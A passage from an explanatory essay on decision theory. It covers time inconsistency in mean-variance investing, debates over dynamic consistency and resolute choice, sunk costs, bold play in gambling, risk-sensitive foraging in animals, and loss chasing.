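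This is a one-share version of the solution in *Naïve Markowitz Policies* (Chen and Zhou, 2022) for an investor who fixes the average in advance. The target depends on the investor's starting wealth, horizon and dislike of variance. In the example it is 100 + e^0.4 / 0.025, or about 160, so the investor starts with 60 in shares. If wealth has risen to 130 after five years, the investor cuts the shareholding to 30. If wealth has fallen to 80, the investor raises the shareholding to 80. The investor therefore compensates for earlier luck by taking less risk after gains and more after losses.

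Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation*, solved the problem for an investor who foresees later changes of mind. When market conditions are constant, the amount is:

amount in shares = (m / k) × e^(−rτ)

Current wealth doesn't appear in this formula. The investor in the example holds 40 in shares throughout, whatever has happened so far.

An investor who replans at every moment keeps solving the original problem with current wealth as the starting point. In the example, this gives a holding of 40 × e^(0.04τ), which falls from 60 at the start to 40 at the end and also does not depend on earlier luck. The replanner's target moves with wealth. After five years, it is about 179 for an investor who has 130 and 129 for one who has 80. The gap between target and wealth, which determines the holding, is about 49 for both.

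| Response | Shares after 5 years, with 130 | Shares after 5 years, with 80 | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Score from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit | 30 | 80 | 119.7 | 28.1 | 109.8 |
| Foresee | 40 | 40 | 116.0 | 25.3 | 108.0 |
| Replan | 49 | 49 | 119.7 | 31.3 | 107.4 |

Replanning gives the same average as committing but with more scatter, so it is worse by the investor's own standard. Chen and Zhou found something similar for an investor who always wants wealth to grow by a given factor from its current level. The replanner does not get the lowest possible variance for the average achieved, and always puts a larger share of wealth at risk than two kinds of investor who foresee their later choices. Chen and Zhou say the three types can't be ranked overall because there is no common standard. The score in the table is the one the investor uses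 at the start, so it favours the plan that is best from there.

The variance measured at the start includes both the scatter within each branch and the scatter between the averages of different branches. Compensation reduces the scatter between averages by bringing rich and poor branches closer together. The committed plan loses its appeal after five years because the investor is then on one branch, and a fresh calculation includes only the scatter still to come. An investor with 130 who holds back is giving up expected gains to stay close to branches that can no longer occur. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) describe this as the investor's incentive to abandon the committed plan.

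Chow and Pavone give a starker case. An agent first pays 0 or 10, with equal chance. Under one plan, it then pays 10 regardless of the first payment, for a total of 10 or 20 and a variance of 25. Under the other, it pays 20 if the first payment was 0 and 10 if it was 10, so the total is always 20. If the variance must stay below 25, the agent chooses the second plan and wastes 10 after good luck. Once the first payment is known, neither option has any variance left, so an agent that recalculated at that point would have no reason to pay the extra 10.

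The committed plan becomes consistent if the investor adopts a different goal. *ε-Monotone Fourier Methods for Optimal Stochastic Control in Finance* (2017) notes that the same plan minimizes the expected squared distance from a fixed target, both at the start and at every later point. An investor who treats 160 as the goal therefore has no reason to deviate. For pension savers who balance average wealth against the risk of a disastrous shortfall, *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization* (2025) similarly turns the committed plan into a consistent one with a fixed target.

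This helps only if the investor has a reason to care about 160 itself, such as needing that sum to buy a house. An investor who only wanted a good average with little variance calculated the figure when they had 100, and would get a different one today. The formulas don't determine whether an agent should feel bound by the earlier figure, which is a question about rational commitment.

Penalizing variance can make an investor prefer less money to more. *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences* (2025) corrects this flaw and still finds that an investor who foresees later choices ignores both current wealth and the path that led to it, so ignoring earlier luck does not depend on the flaw. The correction does lead this investor to hold more in shares.

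### Setting a surplus aside

If wealth exceeds the discounted target, the committed formula gives a negative amount of shares, which is the bet on falling prices described earlier for investors who overshoot a fixed target. In the example, wealth never exceeds the discounted target if trading is continuous and prices move smoothly, but an investor who trades once a year may overshoot it in a very good year.

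The remedy is the same too: withdraw the surplus, as Cui and colleagues proposed in 2012. *ε-Monotone Fourier Methods for Optimal Stochastic Control in Finance* gives the rule for a saver who also pays in money regularly:

withdrawal = current wealth − (discounted target − discounted future contributions)

Suppose the target is 160, two years remain, the bank pays 5%, and the saver will make no more contributions. The discounted target is 160 × e^(−0.1), or 144.8. A saver with 150 withdraws 5.2 and puts the rest in the bank, where it grows to 160. The saver keeps the withdrawn money, but it no longer counts towards the average or the variance. According to *Are target date funds dinosaurs?*, a saver can sometimes withdraw cash this way without reducing the chance of reaching the target.

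*Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-time Cone Constrained Markets* (2014) shows that, in markets with trading restrictions, the committed plan is no longer efficient for the remaining time once wealth passes a certain level, unless it moves everything into the riskless asset. Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, works out exactly when an investor can set cash aside and still improve the balance of return and risk for the money left in the account.

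Setting the surplus aside works for a saver because extra money does no harm outside the account. It wouldn't help an agent that must not gather more than 15 units, because the extra units would still exist. The rule also doesn't help after losses, since a saver who falls behind has no surplus to withdraw and the committed plan still requires more shares.

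## Whether risks already run should affect later choices

The investor who commits to a plan holds back after gains partly because of outcomes that are no longer possible. The butler at the market aims for 3.75 apples because its bus might have been late. Both plans were the best available at the start, and neither agent has miscalculated since. The dispute is over whether a past risk gives an agent any reason to choose differently.

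An agent that received 4, 4 and 4 still has 12 units, so its past receipts affect its present situation. A risk that was run but did not materialize, such as a bus to the market being late, makes no difference once the agent arrives. The arguments for letting bygones be bygones apply only to such risks, although the advice sounds as if it covers receipts too.

### The argument for looking only ahead

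Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, set out the argument with three conditions:

- *Consequentialism*: what an agent chooses at any moment depends only on what can still happen. (This is a rule about decisions over time, not the moral theory of the same name.)
- *Reduction*: the agent ranks plans exactly as it would rank one-off gambles that give the same results in the same circumstances.
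- *Dynamic consistency*: at every later choice, the agent carries out the plan it picked at the start.

An agent that meets all three must have *separable* preferences, which means it can judge a plan branch by branch. If one plan is at least as good as another on every branch and better on at least one, it must be better overall.

The butler's preferences are not separable. If it takes the bus, it can plan to buy 3.75 apples on average at the market, or always to buy 3. Always buying 3 is as good if the bus is late, since both plans then bring nothing, and better if the bus is on time, since 3 is closer to the intended 2.5. Yet from the start, always buying 3 averages only 2 apples, while the other plan averages exactly 2.5. Reduction therefore implies that the butler should set out intending to average 3.75, but consequentialism implies that it should buy 3 once it arrives, so it can't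 follow both principles and also carry out its plan.

In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond reviews a more general result from his 1988 work. He divides the conditions a little differently. His consequentialism condition requires an agent to end up with the same consequences in any two decision problems that make the same consequences achievable. A separate consistency condition requires it to treat the rest of a problem as a new problem. If an agent meets both conditions in every problem with finitely many steps, and small changes in the odds never abruptly reverse its choices, it must maximize expected utility, which means it gives each final result a value and picks the plan with the highest average value.

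Hammond concedes that the result does not really justify this way of choosing. It shows only that critics must explain how they would make a sequence of decisions. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, goes further and treats rationality as avoiding consequences the agent could have known it would regret.

A foreseeable mistake is regrettable in this sense, but bad luck is not. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio because the total, $2,228.41, seems hardly any higher. The man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio.

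An agent with the closest-total goal already maximizes expected utility, so none of this counts against compensating for earlier luck. The table shows how such an agent would judge the butler's two plans with a target of 2.5.

| Plan at the market | Expected squared miss, judged at the market | Judged from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always buy 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Buy 3.75 on average | 3.25 | 4.25 |

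Buying 3 is better at both points, so this agent has no reason to change its mind. The argument is a problem for goals about an average over several branches, such as the butler's actual instruction or Haviv's limit on time in bad states.

### One treat for two children

Machina (1989) objected in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that consequentialism is a form of separability, applied to choices over time. Someone who rejects separability therefore has no reason to accept consequentialism. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) retells Machina's best-known example.

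A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail gets the treat if the coin lands heads. It does, and Benjamin asks for another toss.

If only what can still happen matters, Benjamin is right to ask for a second toss. His mother again has one treat for two children, and she preferred a toss in that situation before. But she would then have the same reason to toss a third time, and would never hand over the treat. She tells Benjamin that he has had his chance. In Machina's view, a risk someone has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", which doesn't make it irrelevant.

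Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would be wrong. If the mother tosses again after heads but not after tails, Benjamin's overall chance of getting the treat is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and Abigail's is only 1/4. They argue that an even chance is worth something in itself, and that the mother would be taking back part of Abigail's. They think this is compatible with another explanation, that the treat has belonged to Abigail since the coin landed.

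The same arithmetic applies to an agent that wants 2.5 apples on average and tosses a coin to decide between 2 and 3. If it tosses once more when the result is 3, but not when it is 2, its average falls to 2.25.

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, doubt that we can learn much about risk in general from the example of the treat, because it depends on fairness and on a prize that can't be divided. They accept that past risks may matter, but only if those risks changed the options the agent now has. If the agent has lost no option it wanted and gained no new one, the option that was best before should still be best.

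They prove, under mild assumptions, that a dynamically consistent agent meets this weaker condition only if its preferences satisfy *betweenness*. Under betweenness, an agent that is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either one and a coin toss to choose between them. The mother's preferences violate betweenness, and so does a goal of 2.5 apples on average. Buying 2 apples and buying 3 both miss by half an apple, while a coin toss between them averages exactly 2.5. So even this milder version of consequentialism is incompatible with the butler's goal.

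### Keeping to a plan without being tied to it

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which the agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later choose something else. Unlike an agent that commits in Strotz's sense, a resolute agent leaves its other options open and doesn't take them. Etchart-Vincent explains that a resolute Odysseus would have listened to the Sirens for a while and then sailed on without being tied to the mast.

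An agent that can't let risks it has already run affect its later choices may end up worse off. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma, 2018) describes an agent called Frieda who chooses between two lotteries decided by a draw from 100 tickets. Lottery C pays $5 million on tickets 90 to 99, and lottery D pays $1 million on tickets 90 to 100. Frieda prefers C because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

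But suppose she chooses only after learning whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she can have $1 million for certain or take a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and she now prefers the certain million. She foresees this, so she pays a small fee in advance to bind herself to C. Whichever ticket comes up, she is worse off by the fee than if she had stayed free and chosen C anyway.

The standard objection to resolute choice is that it requires Frieda to act against her present preference. When she chooses, she wants the certain million, and it seems odd to call it rational to turn that down because of an earlier plan.

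Thoma replies that the objection depends on what Frieda's ends are. If they include getting the gamble she likes best among those still open, she should take the million. But then departing from her plan is no failing, because the original gambles are no longer open. If her ends concern the gambles that were open at the start, she should stick to C. Neither account of her ends supports both demands, so the demands can't be combined to show that she must have separable preferences.

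The third possibility is that Frieda ultimately cares only about the money. Her preferences between gambles are then just ways of pursuing money, and she has considerable freedom in choosing among them, as long as she isn't extremely cautious or reckless. So it isn't irrational for her to act against such a preference, and doing so lets her avoid the fee. Thoma doesn't decide which account is right.

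This defence helps the butler less than it helps Frieda, who can say that both gambles are reasonable ways of getting money. If the household cares only about the apples it actually gets, and wants as close to 2.5 as possible, always buying 3 is the better plan from the start. The butler has a reason to average 3.75 only if someone cares about the average itself.

Bradley and Stefánsson treat Frieda differently from the mother. A person who dislikes risk or regret can avoid both by taking the certain million, and the earlier draw doesn't change that. They therefore advise her to plan from the start to take it, even though she would prefer C if she had to decide everything at once.

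This means giving up reduction, because the ranking of plans now depends on when the agent learns things. The argument for this draws on Hill (2020), who argues that economists have formalized dynamic consistency wrongly. Someone who will learn something before choosing is in a different situation from someone who has to choose now. But the butler can't give up reduction, because its goal concerns only the expected total from the start, which is the same however the information arrives.

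It is also unclear whether anyone can be resolute at will. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, a billionaire offers someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. The billionaire pays before it is time to drink, so by then the person will have no reason to drink. Someone who knows this may be unable to form the intention.

One answer Etchart-Vincent discusses is that every lapse sets a precedent. A person who breaks one plan has less reason to trust the next, so giving in to temptation today puts the value of all later plans at risk. The few experiments available in 2002 suggested that people mostly ignored risks that were over and often departed from their plans. This evidence about behavior doesn't settle what people ought to do.

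Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* traces the disagreement to two views of what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of momentary selves, each of which can influence later selves but can't choose for them. On the other, the agent is the whole person over time, who can choose an entire course of action. The first view fits an agent that foresees its later choices and plans around them, and the second fits resolute choice. Buchak doesn't decide between them, but argues that someone who takes the first view shouldn't also call Frieda irrational for paying the fee, because on that view each of her selves did the best it could. Two people can likewise each act sensibly and still end up with a result that both dislike.

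Suppose a second butler takes over at the market with the same instruction, to bring home 2.5 apples on average. If it applies the instruction only to its own errand, it buys 3. If it sees itself as completing the first butler's errand, it averages 3.75. The household can settle which is right by saying whether the average should be calculated from the departure from home or from the arrival at the market. Theories of personal identity won't help the butler decide.

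### What the agent has and what might have happened

A strict consequentialist can compensate for what it has already received, because that amount counts toward its final total. The past affects its choices only through what it now holds.

Consequentialism does restrict which record the agent may use. An agent that aimed low and was lucky can hold as much as one that aimed higher and was unlucky. Both then have the same remaining options and possible totals, so a consequentialist must treat them alike. The remaining target is the same for both, but the promised amount is larger for the agent that aimed low. An agent that follows the promised amount therefore takes account of a past choice that no longer affects what it can achieve.

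When a goal concerns the total, carrying on as planned relies on what might have happened earlier, which reverses how the usual advice about bygones seems to apply. An agent that has 12 units and keeps intending 3 a round has to justify finishing with about 18 by pointing out that a run of twos was as likely as a run of fours, even though that run of twos can no longer happen. An agent that lowers its aim needs to know only how much it has and how much it wants. Carrying on as planned needs no such justification if the goal applies to each round separately, or if more is always better.

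A defender of the butler could try to avoid the problem by describing the results in more detail. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) includes a summary of Hammond's 1988 paper that was written by Claude Opus 5 and that Hammond called very good. According to the summary, anything that ought to affect a decision has to count as part of the consequences, including regret, sunk costs and the decision process itself. "Six apples, bought under a plan that averages 2.5" could then be a different consequence from "six apples". The butler would formally satisfy consequentialism without changing its behaviour.

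Thoma and Buchak both warn that such descriptions need limits. If any feature of the past can be part of a result, almost any behaviour can count as consistent with the theory. The butler needs an independent reason to care that the bus could have been late but wasn't.

### Promises, fairness and repetition

A promise can provide such a reason. Suppose a household pays a supplier the price of 2.5 apples, and the supplier promises to deliver 3.75 on average if the bus is on time and nothing if it is late. The household has accepted a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. If the supplier then delivers only 3 when the bus is on time, it has taken payment for 2.5 apples while providing an average of 2 across both cases. Similarly, an insurer may keep the premium when a house doesn't burn down, because the owner had cover while the house was at risk.

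This argument works because someone accepted a risk in exchange for something. It doesn't apply to an agent that set its own target, unless others relied on that target. It also stops applying if the household tells the supplier at the market that 3 apples are plenty, because that releases the supplier from the promise.

Fairness is a better reason for the mother to honor her coin toss than for the butler to buy extra apples after a punctual bus. The toss gave two people a chance, and she would wrong one of them by ignoring the result. The butler's extra apples benefit nobody in the case where the bus is late. The same household is at home either way, and it has either a surplus or nothing. Fairness would matter if a late bus meant that a different family went without, but the families would then have to agree to the arrangement before they knew which of them would be lucky.

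Fairness can also be a reason to compensate. Suppose Abigail and Benjamin toss a coin for each treat, and Abigail wins the first three. If fairness means equal chances, the fourth treat should also be decided by an even toss, and Benjamin has no complaint. If it means roughly equal numbers of treats, Benjamin should get the fourth without a toss. This is the same disagreement as the one between the starting average and the closest total, and fairness alone doesn't settle it.

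Repetition is a stronger reason to aim higher. Suppose the butler makes the trip in 300 separate weeks, and the bus is on time in 200 of them. If the butler averages 3.75 apples each time it reaches the market, it brings home 750 in all, or 2.5 a week. If it always buys 3, it brings home only 600. By aiming higher, the butler makes up for late buses that actually occur in other weeks, rather than for a delay that never happened. A consequentialist can accept this reason as long as more trips are to come.

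The reason holds only if apples from a good week can make up for a bad one, for example because the household stores them. It also supports keeping count. If the bus is on time in 220 weeks, a butler following the fixed rule brings home about 825 apples, while one that tracks its running total can collect fewer in later weeks and finish near 750. The fixed rule suits an agent that has no memory from one trip to the next.

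Repetition can also change which plan looks sensible. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, by Thoma, discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 (the bet Koch and Nafziger also use) but said he would accept a hundred of them. A hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5% chance of an overall loss.

Thoma supposes that he evaluates bets by a rule of Buchak's that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. To the worst result, it adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. For a single toss this gives:

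−100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −25

A hundred tosses together are worth as much to the agent as a certain $4,004.56. If he is offered one toss a day for a hundred days and is resolute, he accepts them all. If he instead foresees his later choices and works backwards, he knows he will refuse a single toss on the last day. The day before then also amounts to a single toss, so he refuses that too, and so on back to the first day. He refuses them all, although at the start he would have paid up to $4,004.56 to bind himself to accept. Without a known last day, he cannot begin this backward reasoning and may accept.

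Thoma argues that a resolute agent should try to choose as it would if it considered all the decisions of its life together. For a household, that means deciding how to shop over a year before deciding about one trip. It may settle on an average, a running total or a separate target for each week, but the plan will rarely depend on earlier luck, such as whether the bus was on time last Tuesday.

### Sunk costs

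A *sunk cost* is one that the agent has already incurred and can't recover. Someone who has bought a €50 concert ticket and feels ill on the night is €50 poorer whether they go or stay at home. If they want the most pleasant evening possible, the €50 makes no difference to which they should choose. Going because they have already spent the money is the *sunk cost fallacy*.

A bounded goal can make the same payment relevant. Suppose this person allows themselves €60 a month for concerts and has €10 left. Skipping the next concert is then a sensible response to having wasted the ticket, because the payment counts toward the monthly limit.

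An agent is compensating, rather than honouring a sunk cost, if a stranger who took over with the same goal, running total and options would make the same choice. A stranger who took over the agent's concert budget, with the same amount already spent, would also skip the next concert, so skipping it is compensation. But a stranger who felt ill wouldn't go out tonight just because someone else had paid for the ticket, so an ill agent who goes for that reason is honouring a sunk cost.

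Some philosophers argue that honouring the past can be reasonable even when the stranger would have no reason to do so. Robert Nozick, in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), points out that the tendency can be useful. Someone who knows they hate to waste a ticket can buy one while they are keen, so that they still go out on an evening when they would rather stay in. An agent that tends to put off work could use the same method to avoid a shortfall. As with resolute choice, the disposition benefits the agent even though it sometimes requires an act that looks pointless at the time.

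Thomas Kelly, in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004), argues that later actions can affect whether an earlier sacrifice was in vain. A person may reasonably want to finish a project because others gave up a great deal for it. This could be a reason to make up a shortfall when the work so far required sacrifice. It doesn't support the butler's 3.75 apples, because the risk that the bus would be late involved no sacrifice.

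In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2019), Ryan Doody argues that it can be reasonable to continue a project to protect one's reputation. People judge possible partners partly by whether their conduct over time makes sense, and dropping a project can reveal that something went wrong with a person's plans. This reason is weak when everyone can see that bad luck was the cause, and stronger when others might mistake bad luck for poor judgement. In that case, an open record of what the agent intended and what it received would protect its reputation with less effort than finishing a project that is no longer worthwhile.

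## Taking more risk after losses

An agent that has fallen behind can aim for more in later rounds, or it can choose options with more variable results, which might let it catch up by luck. The five-round agent can only do the first, because the amount it receives varies by 1 no matter what it aims for. When catching up requires gambling, the case for gambling depends on how bad it is to narrowly miss the goal.

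Suppose an agent has one round left and needs 5 units. It can take a sure 3 units or a gamble that pays 0 or 6 with equal chance. Both options average 3 units. The gamble gives a 50% chance of reaching the target, while the sure option gives none. But the expected shortfall is 2.5 units with the gamble and 2 with the sure option. If a surplus does no harm, the agent should gamble only if missing by 2 is more than half as bad as missing by 5.

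### Staking everything to reach a target

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the classic case in the 1960s, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* sets out the calculation. A gambler has 50 units and wants 100. Each bet pays even money, and the gambler gains the stake with probability p or loses it with probability q = 1 − p. For a bet on red at American roulette, p is 18/38, or 47.4%. The gambler plays until reaching 100 or losing everything.

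In *bold play*, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. From 50 units this takes a single bet, which succeeds 47.4% of the time. In *timid play*, the gambler stakes 1 unit at a time. Starting from x units with a target of a, timid play succeeds with probability:

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

For 50 units and a target of 100, this is only about 0.5%. The same formula applies to larger fixed stakes if we measure the starting amount and the target in multiples of the stake.

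| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching 100 | Average number of bets | Average total staked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 47.4% | 1 | 50 |
| 25 | 44.8% | 4.0 | 100 |
| 10 | 37.1% | 24.5 | 245 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 940 | 940 |

The gambler loses an average of 1/19 of a unit for every unit staked. The timid gambler starts with 50 units but stakes 940 in total on average, mostly by betting the same money again, and loses an average of 49.5. The bold gambler stakes all 50 units once and loses an average of 2.6.

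Bold play can call for a higher stake after a loss. A gambler who has 75 units and needs 100 stakes 25 and, if that bet loses, stakes the remaining 50. The chance of reaching 100 from 75 is p + qp, or 72.3%. The second bet is larger because the gambler is now 50 units short of the goal instead of 25. Someone who had won their way up to 50 would stake the same amount.

To prove that bold play is best at unfavourable odds, Siegrist shows that a gambler can't gain by making one different bet and then returning to bold play. For example, a gambler with 50 units could stake 25 first. This leads to 75 or 25 units, from which bold play succeeds 72.3% or 22.4% of the time:

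0.474 × 72.3% + 0.526 × 22.4% = 46.1%

That is less than 47.4%. The same holds for every stake and every amount in hand, so a longer series of changes cannot help either.

But even a gambler with good reason to take risks doesn't always need to take the largest one available, because other strategies can do as well as bold play. For example, a bold gambler with 60 units stakes 40, but staking 10 and then playing boldly from 70 or 50 gives the same 56.5% chance of reaching 100.

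If the odds favour the gambler, the opposite advice applies. When p is 20/38, a gambler who starts with 50 and bets one unit at a time reaches 100 in 99.5% of cases, while one who stakes everything succeeds in only 52.6%. Siegrist proves that betting one unit at a time, called timid play, is then best if all stakes must be whole units. At even odds, a gambler starting from 50 who keeps betting until they have 0 or 100 succeeds half the time, whatever the size of the bets.

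A gambler who is behind therefore has reason to bet big if the odds are bad, but not if they are good and there is plenty of time. A deadline can justify betting big even when the odds are good, because small bets may not close the gap in the rounds that remain. The committed investor, who holds more shares after losses, has good odds but a fixed deadline.

Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why betting the maximum can be a mistake when stakes are limited. Suppose the goal is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. Staking 30 and losing leaves 19, which three wins can raise only to 98. Staking 29 and losing leaves 20, which three wins can raise to 100. The smaller stake is therefore better if wins are rare enough.

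### When it is better not to play

The calculation so far assumes that the gambler must play until reaching 100 or 0. If the gambler can also walk away with 50, the decision depends on what 50 is worth. If reaching 100 is worth 1, ruin is worth 0 and keeping 50 is worth v, then staking everything is worth 0.474 on average, so it makes sense only if v is below 0.474.

If the value of money is proportional to the amount, v is 0.5 and the gambler should decline. If the first 50 units matter more than the next 50, as they do for most people, v is higher and the case for declining is stronger. Siegrist notes that every bet at unfavourable odds lowers the gambler's expected fortune, so no system of stakes can make play worthwhile for someone who wants as much money as possible on average.

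Gambling therefore makes sense only when falling slightly short of the target is nearly as bad as losing everything. Chen's *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* gives the example of a debtor whose creditor will kill him at dawn unless he repays the whole loan. If he owes 100 units, having 99 is as useless to him as having 50. Someone who wants 100 units for a holiday can take a cheaper holiday with 50, so falling short is much better for them than losing everything.

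The evolutionary simulation in Roos and Nau's *Conditionally Risky Behavior vs Expected Value Maximization in Evolutionary Games* shows how much the cliff matters. Agents choose twice between a sure 4 points and a gamble that pays 0 or 8 with equal chance, so every strategy averages 8 points. One strategy gambles first, then plays safe after a win and gambles again after a loss. It ends with 12 points half the time, 8 points a quarter of the time, and 0 points a quarter of the time.

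When Roos and Nau paired agents at random and let the one with more points reproduce, this strategy grew to more than two-thirds of the population, because it often finished slightly ahead and the size of its losses didn't matter. When offspring were proportional to points, it had no advantage, because the size of its losses then mattered and it occasionally scored zero.

### Do hungry animals gamble?

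A small bird in winter faces a natural cliff, because it will die overnight unless it has stored enough energy by dusk. Suppose it can choose between two kinds of food with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. Let x₀ be its current reserves, g the average gain per hour, s the hours left until dusk and x_s the reserves it needs by then. The *energy-budget rule* is to choose the variable food if the bird's expected reserves at dusk, x₀ + gs, are less than x_s, and the steady food if they are more.

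The rule follows from how spread affects the chance of reaching a threshold. Suppose the bird needs 100 units of reserves at dusk, and its reserves are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 for steady food and 20 for variable food.

| Expected reserves at dusk | Survival with steady food | Survival with variable food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 110 | 98% | 69% |

A bird needs an unusually good result to survive if the average amount of food is too low, and such results are more common with variable food. If the average is high enough, the bird only needs to avoid an unusually bad result.

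Early experiments supported the rule. In *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) let caged birds choose between a fixed number of seeds and an even chance of more or fewer, with the same average. When food came fast enough to cover the day's needs, the birds clearly preferred the fixed number in 26 of 34 tests. When it came too slowly, they preferred the variable number in 19 of 20. When supply and need roughly matched, they showed no clear preference in 16 of 30.

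However, by the experiment's figures, gambling could not have provided the hungry birds with enough seeds. They needed about 602 more that day and could expect 270. The most variable rewards gave either nothing or twice the average, so even a bird that won every time would have received only 540. It might still have survived by losing weight, but the rule in its simple form doesn't explain the preference.

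Later evidence has been much weaker. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) reports that only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. It also points out that an animal following the rule would never leave the variable option after a bad result, since a bad result only makes it needier. Yet monkeys and people often leave the variable option after a bad result.

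Mice even showed the opposite pattern. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice had no preference between safe and risky sugar rewards, while mice deprived of food or water avoided the risky ones. This counts against the rule only if the deprived mice were on course to starve, and hungry mice aren't necessarily starving. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided risky patches when travel between patches was short but were indifferent when it was long. They tolerated more risk when food was harder to get, as the rule suggests, but didn't prefer it.

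Houston and Rosenström reject the common inference that low reserves always justify risk. A bird with low reserves and a good food supply should play safe, because it can expect to make up the shortfall. An animal may also have more than one threshold, such as one level of reserves for survival and a higher one for breeding. It may then do best by taking moderate risk, which gives it a chance to breed without endangering its survival.

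In *Keep your budget together!*, Diederich and colleagues had people play several rounds of a game in which they needed a set number of points. Participants chose the risky option over the sure one more often when they needed more points. This was at least partly a sensible response to the rules, since the experimenters had set a threshold.

### What makes it loss chasing

Loss chasing can look like bold play because both can involve raising the stake after a loss, but they differ in their reasons and limits.

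Loss chasers may commit the *gambler's fallacy*, believing that a run of losses makes a win more likely. If the odds are known, earlier losses don't change them. If the odds are uncertain, losses suggest that the game is worse than expected, which is a reason to stop. Bold play doesn't rely on this fallacy, because its stakes are based on the true odds and the amount still needed.

People who chase losses also often want to get back to the amount they started with, even though reaching it brings no special benefit. As with sunk costs, a stranger who took over the remaining 60 of 100 units, with no bill to pay, would have no reason to raise the stake. Someone who raises it only because they started with 100 is treating a past balance as a threshold they need to reach.

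The bold gambler also stops at 100 or when the original stake is gone, while a loss chaser may move the target or find new money. The popular doubling strategy shows why these limits matter.

The doubling gambler stakes 1, and after each loss doubles the stake until a bet wins. A win at any point brings a net gain of 1 unit. For example, stakes of 1, 2 and 4 with a win on the third bet give −1 − 2 + 4 = 1. With unlimited money and no limit on stakes, a win would come sooner or later. With 7 units, the gambler can afford only three losses, and the chance of success at roulette is:

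p + pq + pq² = 1 − q³ = 85.4%

This is just bold play from 7 units with a target of 8. The gambler usually wins 1 and occasionally loses 7, for an average loss of 0.17. More money makes ruin rarer but also more expensive:

| Starting funds | Losses in a row that end play | Chance of winning 1 | Chance of losing everything | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 85.4% | 14.6% | −0.17 |
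| 127 | 7 | 98.9% | 1.1% | −0.43 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | −0.67 |

The average result is 1 − (2q)ⁿ, where n is the number of losses the gambler can afford. Since q is more than a half, the average gets worse as n grows.

Doubling is a good strategy for someone who has 127 units and needs 128, but the risk adds up if they go for another unit after each win. If they set aside each win and start again with 127, their chance of completing 100 rounds without ruin is about 32%. Someone who had wanted 100 extra units from the start could have played boldly for 227 and succeeded about 53% of the time. Each step looks safe when the target moves by 1 unit at a time, but the gambler stakes far more in total.

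### People after gains and losses

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson asked people to choose, after a gain or a loss, between two options with the same average result.

| Earlier result | Choice offered | Chose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Won $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or no bet | 70% |
| Lost $30 | Even chance of winning or losing $9, or no bet | 40% |
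| Lost $30 | One-in-three chance of $30, or a sure $10 | 60% |

Losses didn't make people more willing to take risks in general. Most refused the $9 bet after losing, perhaps because a further loss would have hurt more. But most accepted a gamble that could wipe out the whole $30 loss. Thaler and Johnson called this the *break-even effect*. They called the greater willingness to bet after a gain the *house-money effect*.

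A bounded goal of not losing money would explain the third choice, because only the gamble could achieve it. But for most people, being $20 down is closer to breaking even than to disaster, and their finances don't become sharply worse just below the balance they had a few minutes earlier.

Professional traders can also gamble after losses. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway (2005) studied people who traded Treasury bond futures in Chicago with their own money. These traders were about 16% more likely to take above-average risk in the afternoon after a losing morning than after a profitable one. After losing mornings, they bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than the previous ones, and the price changes they caused soon reversed.

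The pattern suggests a daily account, like the one economists looked for among taxi drivers. But the pattern isn't universal. In *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking* (2010), Liu and colleagues found that professional market makers in Taiwan took more risk in the afternoon after morning gains.

In *The Realization Effect*, Alex Imas (2016) argued that such conflicting results depend partly on whether people have settled their losses. In one experiment, participants received $8 and could bet up to $2 in each of four rounds. Each bet returned seven times the stake with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. After three rounds, some participants had to hand over the money they had lost, while others continued without settling theirs.

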